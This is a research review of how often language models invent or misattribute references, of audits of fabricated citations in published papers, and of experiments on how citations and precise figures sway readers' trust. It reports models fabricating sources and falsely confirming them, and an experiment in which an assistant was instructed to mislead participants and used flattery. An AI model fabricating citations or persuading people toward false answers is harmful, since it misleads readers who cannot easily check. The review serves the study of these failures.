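| *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* | Supply the reference missing from a passage | 26 | 10.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 98.4% (Ministral 3B) |

These rates depend heavily on how close a match must be for a reference to count as real. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, M. Z. Naser scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. References scoring 80 or more counted as real, and the rest as hallucinated. But when a model with web search checked 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 were real.

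Accepting references that score 65 or more lowers the range to 9.3–23.8%, and the rate across all 69,557 references falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. About 2.5% of references resemble no indexed publication, but counting only those would miss invented titles that closely paraphrase real ones. The 17.4% figure is probably the fairest of the three, though it may be slightly high, because eight of 75 lower-scoring references also turned out to be real.

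The choice of threshold can change which model looks better. DeepSeek V3.1 has a lower fabrication rate than Llama 4 Maverick under the strict rule (28.9% against 33.5%) but a higher one under the looser rule (14.0% against 11.8%). In the audit by Xu and colleagues, which used different questions, the rates were 14.2% for DeepSeek and 45.8% for Llama. A ranking of models by fabrication rate is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule and the task. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* describes the same problem in the wider literature, where researchers differ in how they ask for references, which details they check and what they call a hallucination.

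A model can also get a low rate of invented references by declining to answer. In the biomedical audit, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of requests, saying that it could not supply reliable details. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined, and 13.0% of its references were invented. Declining is still better than inventing a reference, but a user who needs a reference would want to know how often a model does each.

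Citations that aren't invented can still be too vague to check. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* reports a small comparison of five models' answers about a children's operation. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none of its 40 citations, but 34 of them mentioned guidelines without enough detail to identify a document. Only three of the 40 were fully verifiable.

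Models also often get details wrong when the paper they cite is real. In the biomedical audit, 30.9% of responses gave a real title with an identifier that led to the right paper. The journal and year were nearly always right in these references, but the author list was right in only about half. In the rest, the model typically gave the correct first author and made up the others. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every detail, and the figure for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 54.6%.

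### Subject, date and wording

Models invent fewer references in subjects that people write about a lot online. Naser found that models invented 26.6% of references in AI and language processing, and 50.1% in structural engineering, where most journals require a subscription. Across the areas of computer science that Xu and colleagues tested, the average rate of invented references ranged from 28.8% for language processing to 80.2% for digital libraries.

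The same pattern appears within psychiatry. Linardon and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews. It invented 6% of its references on major depression and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, a much less familiar condition. This fits the explanation that models invent references on topics where their training data contains few real ones.

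Some extreme figures have causes other than missing knowledge. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Grok 4 Fast invented all of its references on artificial intelligence, mostly by combining parts of the example papers in the prompt. A prompt without those examples might have produced a very different result.

References with recent dates are much less reliable than those with older dates. Xu and colleagues could not verify 27.6% of the references that models dated to 2000 and 98.8% of those dated to 2025. The 2025 figure is unsurprising because most of these models came out during that year and could have learned about very few of its papers.

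Naser tested the effect of publication date by changing the request. All ten models invented references more often when asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones, with average rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. Both averages are well above the overall rate of 41.7%, which is impossible if they cover the same references, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

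Naser also asked the models questions without requesting references, and found no citations in 3,030 answers. The paper concludes that models invent references because they are asked for them, not because of a built-in tendency. This seems too strong, since Naboulsi's post-trained models often invented citations without being asked for any, though the questions were about published works. Naser's software also used a stricter rule when no references were requested, counting a citation only if it had at least two features, such as an author with a year and a journal name, so it would have missed a phrase like "a 2019 Stanford study".

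### Search and newer models

The evidence is mixed on whether access to search reduces invented references. It had no consistent effect on the models Xu and colleagues tested, but they reached the models through another company's service, which may not have switched on the developers' own search tools. Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025) reports that at least a third of the references from a version of GPT-4o with web search were not real.

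Specialised tools look better in the comparison on the children's operation. All 47 citations from OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors that searches the medical literature, were real. GPT-4o invented 5 of 33, and DeepSeek invented 13 of 39. The difference probably depends on whether a system copies a reference from a record it has found or writes one from memory after searching, but these small tests did not examine how the systems work.

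Newer models often invent fewer references, but not always. In Naser's results, GPT-5-mini invented far fewer than GPT-4o-mini, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse than Haiku 3.5. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant increase after earlier declines. The newer models also included more citations per document. If each citation independently has a 6.57% chance of being invented, a document with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one invented citation.

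In the most recent study, *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the prompts from the 2023 study to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that these models rarely invented references. They class the original finding as "expired", which means that the fitted effect in September 2026 was a fifth or less of the original. That label still allows a rate of up to 11%, a fifth of the original 55%, and Queen and Zou note that some models still invent references.

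In the biomedical audit, by contrast, 35.3% of all responses from the five models released in 2026 contained an invented reference, even with refusals included in the total. None of the models in that audit came out after May 2026, and the task was harder because they had to find a reference that suited a particular sentence, whereas a model writing a review can choose which works to cite. In 50 of the 69 passages, which came from published papers, the reference that the researchers removed was itself invented, so a suitable real one may not always have existed. Together, the two results suggest that current leading models cite well on broad topics, but leave open how well they do on narrow ones.

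### Invented references in published papers

Audits of published papers measure the mistakes that remain after authors, editors and reviewers have had a chance to remove them. The largest, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind SciArena), covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

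The researchers' first search left 4.9% of references unmatched. Removing non-academic sources reduced this to 2.33%, and correcting badly extracted titles reduced it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Zhao and colleagues estimated how many of the remaining references were invented, without trying to decide which ones. Some references were already impossible to match before chatbots existed, and their share was fairly stable until late 2022. They treated that share as ordinary error and attributed only the excess to AI. For example, if 1% of references had been unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% afterward, they would estimate that 0.4% of the later references were invented.

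| Source | What it covers | Estimated share of invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in these four sources in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, which has a low rate of invented references but very many papers.

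Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references. The share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accept some of a model's suggestions without checking them, rather than that a few authors generate whole reference lists. Areas of arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had higher rates of unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44.

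Journal review removed few invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the biomedical test of 26 models, produced a much lower estimate with a different method. His team's audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covered 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million checked. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped.)

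The 4,046 fabricated references amount to about 0.4 per 10,000 references. They appeared in 2,810 papers, or about one paper in 880. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose steeply, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

The share of affected papers therefore rose about tenfold. The twelvefold increase reported in the news is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. AI may not have caused the whole increase. Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals the archive includes.

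In computer science, Xu and colleagues found 603 untraceable references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences, or about 2.7 per 10,000 references. One paper in 116 contained at least one. When references with wrong details are also counted, the share of affected papers averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. The rate was steady in the earlier years, so people were already making such errors before they had chatbots.

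### Why the two largest audits disagree

Zhao and colleagues estimate that about 27 per 10,000 references in PubMed Central are invented, about 65 times the rate in the *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues. Both teams examined PubMed Central, so the type of paper cannot explain the whole difference.

Timing accounts for part of the gap. The 0.4 is an average over three years, while the 27 is for August 2025. At the end of 2025, the *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or about 1.3 per 10,000 references, since it checked about 39 references per paper. The remaining gap is about twentyfold.

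A more important reason is probably that the teams checked different kinds of references. The *Lancet* audit included only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it indexes, and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). Because PubMed has no number for a paper that doesn't exist, the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried another paper's number, and many invented references presumably had no number at all.

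The gap would close completely only if about 1.1% of the excluded references were invented. That rate is high, but lower than Zhao and colleagues' estimate for SSRN. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article listed nine suspicious references in a single materials science paper, including one by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The audit could not have caught them because PubMed doesn't index the journal.

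The teams also defined invented references differently. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as invented if they could not find it in any of four databases. Their program's precision was 91% in a check, so around 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be false alarms. But Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate how many fabricated references the program missed.

Zhao and colleagues' figure includes anything that has made references harder to match since 2022. If a chatbot reworded a real paper's title while formatting a reference list, that reference could count towards the excess. Very recent papers may also take time to appear in the databases. The researchers consider their figure a lower bound because their matching was lenient, but these effects could make it too high.

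A smaller audit by *Nature* suggests that the *Lancet* figure is much too low. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that an AI tool ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. Reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, 22 cited no such work, and 13 were unclear.

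The 65 affected publications are about 1.6% of the sample. If the same rate held for all 7 million or so publications from 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. The *Lancet* rate for that year was 0.2%. The *Nature* figure is also likely to be low, because the tool found some risk in a few hundred other publications that nobody checked by hand, and the sample came only from five large publishers. If the affected publications each had as many references, and as many invented ones, as those in the *Lancet* audit, the rate would be at least 6 per 10,000 references. This is between the other two estimates, although the sample wasn't limited to biomedicine.

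Even the highest of these rates is far below the rates for models working from memory. The simplest explanation is that most references in published papers don't come from a chatbot. If models invented a third of the references they suggested, unchecked suggestions would need to make up only about 1.2% of arXiv's references to produce its 0.39% rate. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of respondents said they mostly used Google Scholar's "cite" button to prepare references. But 13 of 75 AI users admitted to citing AI-suggested papers without reading them, and such habits could produce many invented references over millions of papers.

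### Real sources that do not support the claim

All of these audits check whether a source exists, but most do not check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that wholly invented references are the "tip of the iceberg". He considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations from AI a bigger problem, and one that nobody can yet detect reliably.

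Checking only that a link works can mislead, because the link may lead to an unrelated paper. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the fabricated references in Linardon and colleagues' study, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. In the biomedical audit, one model gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and the heart, but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

Checking only that a cited source exists can miss many errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve real cases and statutes before answering. It counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support its claim. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Because the tools draw on databases of real law, many of these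 answers would have passed such a check.

Research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, have a similar weakness. In the study of commercial models and agents with real search results, only 3–13% of web addresses were fabricated. But Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepTRACE* that, depending on the system, only 40% to 80% of citations supported the statements they were attached to. These systems and the legal tools date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

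### Guessing when the answer is unknown

More recent figures are available for a related behaviour. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on which models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of abstaining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

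The firm put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In October, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

These percentages are the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. They don't directly measure how often models invent references, or what share of all their answers are wrong. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, guesses wrongly on six and abstains on four has a hallucination rate of 60%. Another that gets 40 right, guesses wrongly on 12 and abstains on 48 has a rate of 20%, even though it gave twice as many false answers. On this test, leading models still differ greatly in how readily they guess.

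## How citations change readers' trust

Suppose a shopper reads in an AI model's answer that Hartmann and Oyelaran recommend the Alder 200 jug. The reference may make the answer more believable and lead the shopper to buy the jug, and the shopper may look up the article. Researchers measure these effects separately. *Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how accurate or believable they find an answer. *Reliance* is what people do with the answer, such as buying the product or changing their own opinion to match. *Checking* is whether they look at the support for the answer. Biswas and Lin take the distinction between trust and reliance from research on how people work with machines.

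How much people say they trust an answer, whether they act on it, and whether they check its references don't always go together. Someone may buy a cheap jug on advice they only half believe, or check a reference because the decision is important, even if they trust the answer. So higher trust ratings don't prove that people will act on an answer, and people who don't check it may still doubt it.

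### Working links and broken ones

In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults the answers Google's AI search had given to nine queries (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). Five queries were about policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The others were about inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and climate change. The sample roughly matched the US population in gender and ethnicity, but only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults.

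The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six groups, which all saw the same wording. One group saw the plain AI answer and another saw it with clickable links to sources. The other four saw the text as an ordinary search result, with coloured highlights, with a rating from other users, or after an explanation of how AI search works. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The trust score is the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

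| Comparison | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links, against the plain AI answer | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| One bad link, against all links valid | −0.021 (not significant) | −0.008 (not significant) |
| Highlights, against the plain AI answer | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Orange highlights only, against orange and green | −0.338 | −0.490 |
| Low user rating, against a high one | −0.213 | −0.286 |

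Links raised trust by 0.091 points, or about 1.5% of the scale's range. The main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as independent, which makes this result look more certain than it is. As a stricter test, Li and Aral shuffled the group assignments 500 times. An effect at least this large appeared in 3% of the shuffles, so links probably do raise trust slightly.

To test whether the links had to be valid, the researchers replaced one link in some of the answers shown to the links group. The replacement was broken for five queries and led to an irrelevant page for two. They left out the remaining two queries because Google's answers to them were already faulty. A bad link lowered trust by 0.021 points, which could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.05 points to a very slight rise, so a bad link probably cancelled at most about half the benefit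 of having links.

This is good evidence that readers overlook a single broken link. But the other links in each answer were valid, so it doesn't show that readers would trust an answer with only invented sources as much as a well-sourced one. The evidence is much weaker for links to irrelevant pages, the closest match to misattributed references. With only two queries, the margin of error includes a fall in trust larger than the whole gain from links.

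When asked how governments fight inflation, Google's AI search included higher spending and tax cuts in its answer. These are remedies for deflation, and the article it cited was about fighting deflation. Yet this was one of only three queries for which links significantly raised trust, along with those about jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police. Links made no clear difference on subjects such as gun control, immigration and healthcare, where many people already have firm opinions.

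The links also prompted people to look a little more closely. Participants spent about six seconds longer on pages with links and made 0.33 more clicks per page. Li and Aral counted every click, including clicks on the rating buttons, so the figure does not measure how often people opened a source. Participants spent most of the extra time on the first three answers. Even so, people whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust that answer significantly less.

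Links raised trust most among people without a college degree, people who did not work in technology, and Democrats. These groups also trusted AI answers less overall than graduates, technology workers and Republicans did, so links may matter most to people who are wary of AI. The effect of links did not differ significantly by experience with AI, although Li and Aral write in their discussion that people with less experience were more affected.

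### Warnings and made-up ratings

The highlights showed readers how well other web pages supported each statement. Green meant Google had found similar content, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. On average, the highlights lowered trust by 0.157 points, which was a larger effect than the increase from links.

Li and Aral report that both versions reduced trust, but nearly all of the reduction seems to come from the version with only orange highlights. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points, while orange and green together barely changed it. No version had only green highlights, so we can't tell from this experiment whether marking well-supported statements reduces trust.

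A fall in trust is not necessarily bad, because the claims marked in orange were ones for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so it is unclear whether they doubted the orange claims in particular or became suspicious of everything.

The user ratings were invented. A line under the answer gave the percentage of users who had supposedly found AI answers on the topic helpful, but Li and Aral had picked the number at random, between 65% and 95% in the high version and between 5% and 35% in the low one. The low ratings reduced trust by 0.213 points compared with the high ones, more than twice the effect of adding links. The ratings affected trust even though Li and Aral had warned all participants at the start that some information might be fictitious.

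### Relevant, random and checked citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers cut each answer to three sentences and added zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as small numbers, and participants could hover over one to see its web address.

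The researchers' software, not ChatGPT, supplied these citations. For some participants, it searched Google for pages relevant to the answer. For others, it reused web addresses from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax.

Ding and colleagues found that average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After they adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

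Random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points over having none. According to the abstract, even random citations increased trust, but the paper reports no direct test of this. It compares answers without citations only with answers where participants had checked a random citation. Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations and 7.55 for the checked answers, and the difference was not significant.

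The drop in trust from random citations seems to conflict with Li and Aral's finding that a bad link made no difference. One possible reason is that every citation was wrong in the random condition, whereas Li and Aral replaced a single link. But people could discover the wrong citations only by moving the mouse over them, and they did so for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For these checks alone to lower average trust by 0.27 points, trust in the checked answers would need to have fallen by about 2.7 points. Average trust in those answers was 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the averages for answers with citations.

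Much of the penalty may therefore reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the margins of error too narrow. If the margins should be twice as wide, the gain from relevant citations would still be statistically significant, but the gap between relevant and random citations would not.

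Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, and the abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when people checked. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to check. They start from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not supervising them, which implies that people check because they already have doubts. The data fit this explanation at least as well as the idea that checking reduced trust.

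Ding and colleagues also expected people who checked a random citation to trust the next answers less, but they found no significant change. Perhaps participants did not take in the web address, or they thought the answer was right even though the source was odd.

Checking here was also very shallow. Moving the mouse over a citation shows its web address, which can reveal an obvious mismatch but not whether the page supports the claim. About 58% of people with five citations moved the mouse over at least one, compared with 25% of those with one citation. Some may have done so by accident, since five citation numbers are easier to brush with a mouse than one.

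Both experiments, like the votes in Search Arena, suggest that readers respond mainly to the presence of citations. Neither experiment indicates that a reference is more persuasive because it is invented.

### What users write next

People in an experiment know that researchers want their opinion of each answer. To see how users respond in ordinary use, Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. They come from two collections of conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one that users had agreed to let researchers record.

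In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that somebody could check. A language model sorted these responses into three kinds:

- *Accepting* means carrying on without questioning the answer.
- *Checking* means asking for evidence or confirmation, for example "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
- *Challenging* means saying that the answer is wrong or proposing a different one.

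Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but only 81% of the "accepting" labels. The review did not measure how many checks or challenges the model missed, so the 28.7% is approximate.

The records also do not show clicks or visits to other websites. A user who opened a source, found that it supported the claim and moved on is counted as accepting, just like one who never thought of checking. Because the 28.7% includes only visible scrutiny, the other 71.3% can't all be assumed to be blind trust.

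Users often had little to inspect, because 31.9% of these answers vaguely appealed to research in the saved text and only 1.33% gave a web address. Some addresses may have appeared in side panels that the records leave out. Among answers from the search service Perplexity that used more specific, citation-like wording, 39.8% had no source in the saved record.

When a claim has no source, the easiest way to check it is to ask the chatbot that produced it. The consultants who asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation got more statistics in reply, and a model that has invented a reference can just as easily give a false confirmation that it exists.

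Readers scrutinized answers with web addresses more than answers without them. After adjusting for topic, answer length and platform, the ratio of checking to accepting was 73% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 86% higher. For vague appeals to research or experts, the increases were 18% and 7%.

This does not contradict the experiments, because a person can find an answer more believable and still have questions about it. Users who have just asked for a source are also more likely to receive a link, and they may keep asking questions for the same reason they asked for the source. Biswas and Lin did not assign links at random, so they cannot separate the effect of a link from the circumstances that led to it.

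Hedged wording such as "may be" was much less strongly associated with scrutiny than links were. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after hedged answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations about technical problems, users checked hedged answers slightly more but challenged them less. A user whose program still fails may be less inclined to dispute a suggestion that the chatbot already called uncertain.

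Scrutiny also varied greatly between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% or more of the answers. Conversations about technical help or factual information were more than twice as likely to be in this group as those about writing. A user who had questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of this difference disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation. Some users question many answers throughout a conversation, or some tasks lead them to, and there is only modest evidence that questioning one answer makes a user more likely to question the next.

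### Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

People who use the same assistant for months might learn how far to rely on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this over five conversations. Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered those again. The researchers measured reliance by counting how often people switched to the advisor's answer.

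OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the advisor in the first three experiments. Jones and colleagues told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to give false information. In the first four conversations it was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

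| Final question | Feedback | Switched after an always-right record | Switched after an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. When people had answered a question correctly and with great confidence, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% of them to switch answers. A previously accurate assistant persuaded 38%, but the gap could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 3% would have switched at random.

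The figures for questions that people were unsure about are less alarming than they look, because about 40% would have switched by chance. They also come from two separate experiments, one with feedback and one without. The third experiment, on the confident answers, assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern, so a difference between the groups of participants is unlikely to explain the result.

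When people got feedback, they learned from the assistant's record, and reliance on the consistently wrong assistant fell to 21%. But a good record made a later error more dangerous. In the final conversation of the third experiment, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer, and 67% of people gave up a correct answer at the urging of an assistant that had been right four times. They had been 95% confident in that answer on average.

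Part of the assistant's influence came from its arguments. In the third experiment, it persuaded 17% of people when it stated an answer without giving reasons, compared with 42% after a conversation. Feedback also affected reliance on these unexplained answers, which was 25% after an accurate record and 6% after an inaccurate one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

Participants' ratings of the assistant did not always match how much they relied on it. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, participants noticed that the consistently wrong assistant made more mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it was wrong at an average of 4.0, compared with 3.0 for the accurate one. They still switched to its answer just as often, so a survey of trust alone would have suggested that they had learned something without showing that their reliance was unaffected.

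Participants were also poor at judging why an assistant was wrong. Jones and colleagues had instructed the consistently wrong assistant to mislead participants, but even with feedback, those who had dealt with it rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, some participants talked to another person instead of the AI. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% of those talking to the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those talking to a person. The rate for the AI then fell if it was wrong half the time. Reliance on AI therefore seems to start high and fall after bad experiences, more than it grows through good ones.

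People's own knowledge gave them some protection against false arguments. Combining the experiments, the researchers estimate that for someone 90% confident in an answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued against it. For someone 50% confident, the difference was about one point. People who consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer therefore have little of this protection.

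Jones and colleagues recorded the assistant's tactics but did not test citations. The assistant appealed to authorities in only about 6% of conversations, and these appeals were associated with less persuasion. The association disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the assistant's other tactics. The models also appealed to authority more often when a participant disagreed with them, so the result doesn't show that citing an authority is ineffective. Flattery was more consistently associated with success, but the researchers did not randomly assign either tactic.

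These persuasion rates do not measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. Developers do not normally tell an assistant to defend a wrong answer, and one that was always wrong would soon lose its users. The shifts in confidence were also much larger than those in most experiments on political persuasion. The assistant that was reliable until the last conversation may be the closest to everyday use, since current models are right about many of the things users can easily check.

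The feedback in these experiments was also unusually clear and quick. A reader who never looks up a reference gets no feedback on it. In Ding and colleagues' study, participants who checked a random citation got some feedback, but an unrelated web address does not show whether the answer is wrong, and their trust in later answers did not fall.

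## How numbers and quantities of facts change readers' opinions

The assistant that Jones and colleagues tested changed far more minds when it argued for an answer than when it only stated one. Language models' arguments tend to be full of figures, and psychologists studied how figures affect people long before chatbots existed. Some of their experiments change only one number, while chatbot experiments usually change many facts at once. Changing many facts is closer to what users see but makes it harder to tell what persuaded participants.

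### Precise numbers

In 2014, Alexandra Jerez-Fernández, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether people take an exact number as a sign of confidence. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that 187 undergraduates saw answers that other people had supposedly given to ten questions. Some answers were exact ("2,611 miles") and others were rounded ("2,600 miles"). The students thought the people who gave exact answers were more confident.

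In a second experiment, 163 people guessed what products cost in a game like *The Price Is Right*. Audience members suggested prices such as $60 or $63, and the players chose whose advice they wanted in later rounds. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, the players clearly preferred the more precise advisers, though neither account gives the size of the preference.

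These experiments isolate the form of a number well, since $60 and $63 are almost the same suggestion, but they measure which adviser people choose, not how much people change their own estimates. *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Schultze, 2020) measured how much people followed advice, in a preregistered study of 195 participants. More precise advice had more influence, though not every increase in precision added to it. Participants who thought the advice was better also followed it more, which fits the idea that people treat precision as a sign of quality.

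*The Too-Much-Precision Effect* describes five experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs in negotiations over property, jewellery, cars and jobs. The more precise an opening offer was, the more it influenced amateurs. This was also true of experts, but only up to a point, beyond which they took the extra precision as a sign of incompetence. Experts did not react this way when the person making the offer gave reasons that made them seem competent. A language model can presumably write such reasons as easily as it writes precise numbers.

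Extra digits can also make a number less believable to the public. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, showed 3,422 US adults a made-up estimate of their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The estimate was always close to 2%, with up to three decimal places, as in 2.133%. Whole numbers were the most believable, with 7–10% more participants rating them highly believable, but precision explained only about 0.3% of the variation in ratings. Participants also remembered whole numbers better.

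The "congruence principle", which *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* attributes to Budescu and Wallsten, could reconcile these results. According to this principle, the precision of an estimate should match how uncertain the outcome is, and people lose credibility if they give an exact prediction of something nobody can calculate. A distance in miles can be measured, but nobody can know a person's lifetime cancer risk to a thousandth of a percentage point. If readers apply this principle, false precision will be most convincing where a real measurement is conceivable. They would accept the claim that the Alder 200 removes 97.3% of microplastics, but a value score of 9.137 might look silly to them.

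In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found little sign that admitting uncertainty makes advice less persuasive. Such an effect would be expected if exact numbers persuade because they convey confidence. The study added confidence intervals to advice in 12 experiments with 17,615 participants. In a typical experiment, people predicted the total points in a football game and then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45. Some also saw that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. All participants could submit either their own prediction or the model's, and won money for accuracy. In 11 of the 12 experiments, people followed the advice at least slightly more when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

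By contrast, an experiment in several countries found that stating the uncertainty around a number made it seem slightly less trustworthy when the uncertainty was given in numbers, and lowered trust more when it was given in words (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*). Both results can be true, because one concerns how people used advice and the other how they rated a number. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an interval may persuade people by showing them that their own guess falls outside it. An invented interval could do this too. The AI readers in Pradhan and Goley's experiments often followed a source whose interval was mathematically impossible.

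### A meaningless equation

Mathematics can impress people even when it makes no sense. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 US adults who reported having a postgraduate degree to rate the quality of two pieces of research from 0 to 100, based on their abstracts. One was about food sharing among foragers, and the other about how a criminal record affects job applicants. At the end of one abstract, chosen at random, Eriksson added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with this equation:

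TPP = T₀ − fT₀d_f² − fTPd_f

The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols don't correspond to anything in either abstract. The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
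| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

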